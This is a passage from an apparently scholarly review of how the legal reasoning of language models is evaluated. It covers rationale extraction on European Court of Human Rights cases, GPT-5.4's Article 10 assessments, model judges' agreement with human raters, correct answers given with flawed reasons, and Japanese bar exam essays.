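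ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven. Ten cases are too few to rank the two techniques, but both performed poorly.

*Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about a flat in Moscow and an eviction, provides an example of a failed rationale. ISR selected 25 fragments, among them "agreement . 7 . on" and "in moscow . 9 . on 10". Expert B called them "just random words", but they follow a pattern, since 14 of the 25 run across the number that begins a new paragraph of the judgment. The classifier may have been responding to the layout of the document, in which case the fragments accurately show its reason, though the reason is a bad one. Or ISR may have selected the wrong fragments, and the classifier used something else. Expert B's assessment would be the same in either case. Deleting the paragraph numbers and running the classifier again would help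 show which explanation is right.

Expert A chose whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them. In *Vassallo v. Hungary*, a father tried to have his children returned to Spain after their mother settled with them in Hungary. Expert A's selection recounts where the family had lived, when the mother left, when the father applied and what the courts ordered. One of ISR's passages from the same case ends before naming what the constitutional court had "cancelled". Across the ten cases, Expert A marked 91 passages totalling 3,959 tokens, while MaRC marked 168 totalling 5,183. Expert A selected less text but kept the order of events, which matters under Article 6 because the complaint is often that proceedings took too long.

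Differences in formatting made the comparison slightly uneven. In the published examples, the machine-selected text is all in lower case, with stray spaces and markers for unrecognised characters, while Expert A's passages look like normal prose. Expert B could therefore probably tell which was which. The formatting also made the fragments harder to read, but they lacked verbs and subjects as well, which better formatting would not fix.

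Expert A's passages also don't explain what the classifier did, though they justify the outcome well. Expert A already knew the outcome and was looking for passages to support it, and never saw the classifier's prediction.

### Written reasons for the same court

A language model that writes full sentences avoids the problem of fragments. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to predict whether the Court had found a violation of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. The prediction was still "yes" or "no", but the model also had to write an assessment of up to about 1,000 words. It received the facts and the national law as the Court had set them out, and a list of the precedents the Court had cited, so it did not have to establish the facts or search for case law.

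The Court normally examines such complaints in four steps. It asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it pursued a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. One prompt let the model organise its own assessment. Another set out these steps as a legal expert had described them. With a third, the model first worked out a method from the Court's official guide to Article 10.

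Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, read 60 of the model's assessments on 22 cases alongside the Court's own. They noted whether each step was present, rated how comprehensively the model covered it from 0 (missing) to 5, and rated the whole text for conciseness from 1 to 5.

| Prompt | Steps present | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method given | 96% | 3.95 | 3.87 | 82% |
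| Expert's steps | 100% | 4.45 | 4.38 | 77% |
| Official guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.10 | 77% |

The expert's steps produced the best-rated reasoning but did not increase the number of correct predictions. The Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always answering "violation" would also score 77%, and the best prompt got just one more case right than that. Among the 60 assessments, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was 0.08.

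Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not indicate the quality of reasoning. Their data are consistent with that, but don't rule out a moderate correlation between the two. Even if the 60 assessments were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.18 to 0.33. Several assessments were about the same case, so the real uncertainty is larger. The ratings also cluster near the top of the scale, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

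An average near 4, which means "good" on this scale, also seems at odds with their description of the reasoning as shallow. They base that description more on their reading of individual cases. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, which was about printouts and photocopies sent to prison, the model followed the expert's steps and wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the interference unlawful. An unlawful interference violates Article 10, so that finding should have settled the answer. Instead, the model went on to the remaining steps and did not base its prediction on unlawfulness. The objection to detached reasons describes this situation, in which a stated reason fails to constrain the decision.

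The model was at a disadvantage on that step. The Court had accepted that the interference was lawful partly because the parties did not dispute it, and the facts given to the model did not mention this. The model had no such disadvantage on necessity, but its treatment of that step was weaker and scored only 2. It missed the practical point, which the Court accepted, that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies, as opposed to published books, for hidden messages.

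GPT-5.4 also reasons before it writes its assessment. OpenAI charged for an average of 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of this reasoning per answer, depending on the prompt, but provides only a short summary, which was often empty. Raina and colleagues did not assess the hidden reasoning, which they compare to the Court's private deliberations. They acknowledge that the reasons stated in a fluent assessment may therefore not be the ones that produced the decision.

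### Models as judges of legal reasons

Because expert readers are expensive, both groups tried using language models to assess the reasons. The assessment of ten cases by Namazov and colleagues cost thousands of euros.

One measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Namazov and colleagues gave three open models the 30 sets of passages that Expert B had assessed. On sufficiency, the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, reached a kappa of 0.40 with Expert B, but the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71. On support, its kappa was 0.29, with an interval that included zero. Showing Llama four of Expert B's verdicts as examples lowered both kappas.

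The models could agree closely with each other but not with the lawyer. When Mixtral and Gemma were given polished versions of Expert B's comments as examples, their kappa on sufficiency was 0.87 with each other, but only 0.19 and 0.21 with Expert B. Agreement between two model judges may therefore reflect only a tendency they share.

Raina and colleagues found something similar with three stronger judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7). The judges agreed with each other more than the students did when rating comprehensiveness, scoring 0.41 against the students' 0.09 on a scale like kappa's. Each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

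The figure of 0.09 understates how closely the students agreed. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all the ratings were high, so chance alone would produce much of that agreement. Pairs of students also agreed 97% of the time on which steps were present, but they marked almost every step as present, so they would have agreed about 96% of the time by chance.

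Low agreement among the students also limits how well any judge could match them. If 0.09 is treated as the reliability of one student's rating, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of three:

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

Even a judge that measured quality perfectly would then be expected to correlate with that average at only √0.23, or about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks better compared with 0.48 than with 1. The weak correlations may therefore be due as much to noise in the students' ratings as to faults in the judges.

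The students and the model judges did rank the three prompts in the same order. Model judges may therefore be useful for comparing prompts over many cases, where errors in individual ratings average out, but they are less suited to deciding whether a particular argument is sound. The students rated the step on necessity lowest, while the model judges rated the step on legitimate aims lowest for two of the prompts.

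### Right answers with wrong reasons

Researchers have also looked for unsound reasons behind correct answers about US civil procedure, the rules for conducting lawsuits. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal tests, treats applying a rule and stating the outcome as separate kinds of reasoning. In one example, a company sells most of its goods in Texas, has a factory in Florida, and has its headquarters in California, where its chief executive and board work. Its principal place of business is California, because the Supreme Court has ruled that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct its activities. A program that merely associated large companies with California would give the same answer without applying the rule.

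*Archimedes-AUEB at SemEval-2024 Task 5* (Chlapanis, Androutsopoulos and Galanis, 2024) was an early attempt to count how often a model's explanations for its correct decisions matched an expert's analysis. Given a question from a civil procedure textbook and a proposed answer, a system had to decide whether the answer was correct. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small model that is now several generations old, to make these decisions and explain them. A law professor and a law student then compared the explanations for 16 correct decisions with the textbook author's analysis, and found that eight matched.

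In one of the eight mismatches, a programmer in Texas had done work for a company in Illinois that refused to pay. According to the textbook, the court could transfer the case to Illinois but probably would not, because neither the convenience of witnesses nor the interests of justice required it. The model's decision was right, but its explanation was that the venue was inappropriate because the case belonged in Texas. This confuses whether a court may hear a case with whether another court would be more convenient.

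Sixteen cases give only a very rough estimate of how often this happens. If they were a random sample of the model's correct decisions, the 95% Wilson interval for the share with matching explanations would run from 28% to 72%. If the true share were 70%, a sample of 16 would contain eight or fewer matches about one time in thirteen. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of 50% would take about 385 cases. The 16 cases do show that this model gave wrong reasons for some right answers, and that this was not rare.

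The model also performed poorly enough that many of its correct decisions may have been luck. Only 17 of the 84 proposed answers in the original development set were correct, so a model that rejected them all would have scored 80%. This model scored 67% on an enlarged version of that set.

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) used 175 questions from the same textbook, but as multiple choice instead of yes-or-no. GPT-4o answered 73.7% of them correctly, but only 44.5% both correctly and with no detected error in its reasoning. By this count, about two in five of its right answers had faulty reasons.

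That figure is probably too high, because GPT-4o was also the evaluator and sometimes marked sound steps as wrong. On reasoning from four other models, it accepted between 86% and 94% of sound steps. GPT-4o's own answers averaged 5.6 steps. If the evaluator accepts 90% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, it will accept every step of a flawless answer of that length only about 55% of the time (0.9^5.6).

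One published example looks like a false alarm of this kind. In it, Marla has moved to Denver for a two-year course and has no definite plans to leave, so in law she is domiciled in Colorado. A model reached that answer, but the evaluator marked one of its steps as mistaken for calling her intentions "somewhat ambiguous", although Mishra and colleagues also describe her plans as ambiguous.

People also checked 120 answers from the four other models. The published rates imply that 49 of these answers were right and that 34 of those, about 69%, had no errors in the reasoning. On all 175 questions, the automatic evaluator passed fewer than half of the same models' right answers. The human figure is more trustworthy, but it still means that nearly a third of the right answers had an error in the reasoning.

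### What the right statutes repair

In the essay part of the Japanese bar examination, candidates have to find the legal issues in a long story, choose the relevant law and apply it, whereas a textbook question usually states the law that decides it. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus answer 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 examinations. Each model answered each question three times, once with the question alone, once with worked examples from earlier years, and once with both the examples and the text of the relevant statutes. Seven law faculty experts, one for each subject, graded the 189 answers out of 100.

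The average score was 25.6, just above the 25 a real candidate needs to avoid failing outright. No answer earned the top grade; 10 were rated "good" and 17 "adequate". Choi and colleagues advise caution in comparing these scores with human candidates' scores, because they could not reproduce the official marking and only one expert graded each subject. All three models date from April 2025 or earlier.

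Comparing the answers given with and without the statutes shows the effect of having the right law. A law graduate also checked every law and precedent the models mentioned.

| Model | Average score: examples → with statutes | False citations: examples → with statutes |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.4 → 30.5 | 30.8% → 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 16.8 → 17.6 | 11.5% → 10.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 30.4 → 37.1 | 17.6% → 5.1% |

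False citations fell in all three models, but only Claude 3 Opus scored much higher. For o3, the share of false citations fell by about a quarter while its score rose by about one point.

The experts' comments suggest why. They criticised missing or wrong statutes in 11 of the 32 answers they commented on when only worked examples were supplied, and in 6 of 36 when the statutes were supplied. Criticism of weak application of the law to the facts hardly changed, at 10 of the 32 and 10 of the 36. Comments were optional and the numbers are small, so the fall from 11 to 6 could partly be chance, but the separate check of citations also showed an improvement.

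The models had most trouble with precedents, which the researchers did not supply. Across all 189 answers, 67% of the precedents they cited were false, compared with 15% of the laws. Besides preventing false citations, the supplied statutes may have pointed the models to the issues that mattered, because one of the researchers had selected them with the help of published answers. A lawyer using a search tool would not have a list that good and might see a smaller improvement.

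Of all the tasks, these essays are the least like a yes-or-no question, but some require the candidate to answer one. In one, a trader has agreed to buy matsutake mushrooms, and the candidate must decide, with reasons, whether the seller's claim for the price is justified. A model could get the verdict right and still misapply the law, as Llama-2 did with the unpaid programmer. Models with low essay marks will not necessarily do badly on short statements like those in COLIEE. Graders take marks off for every issue an essay leaves out, but a model judging a COLIEE statement is given the issue.
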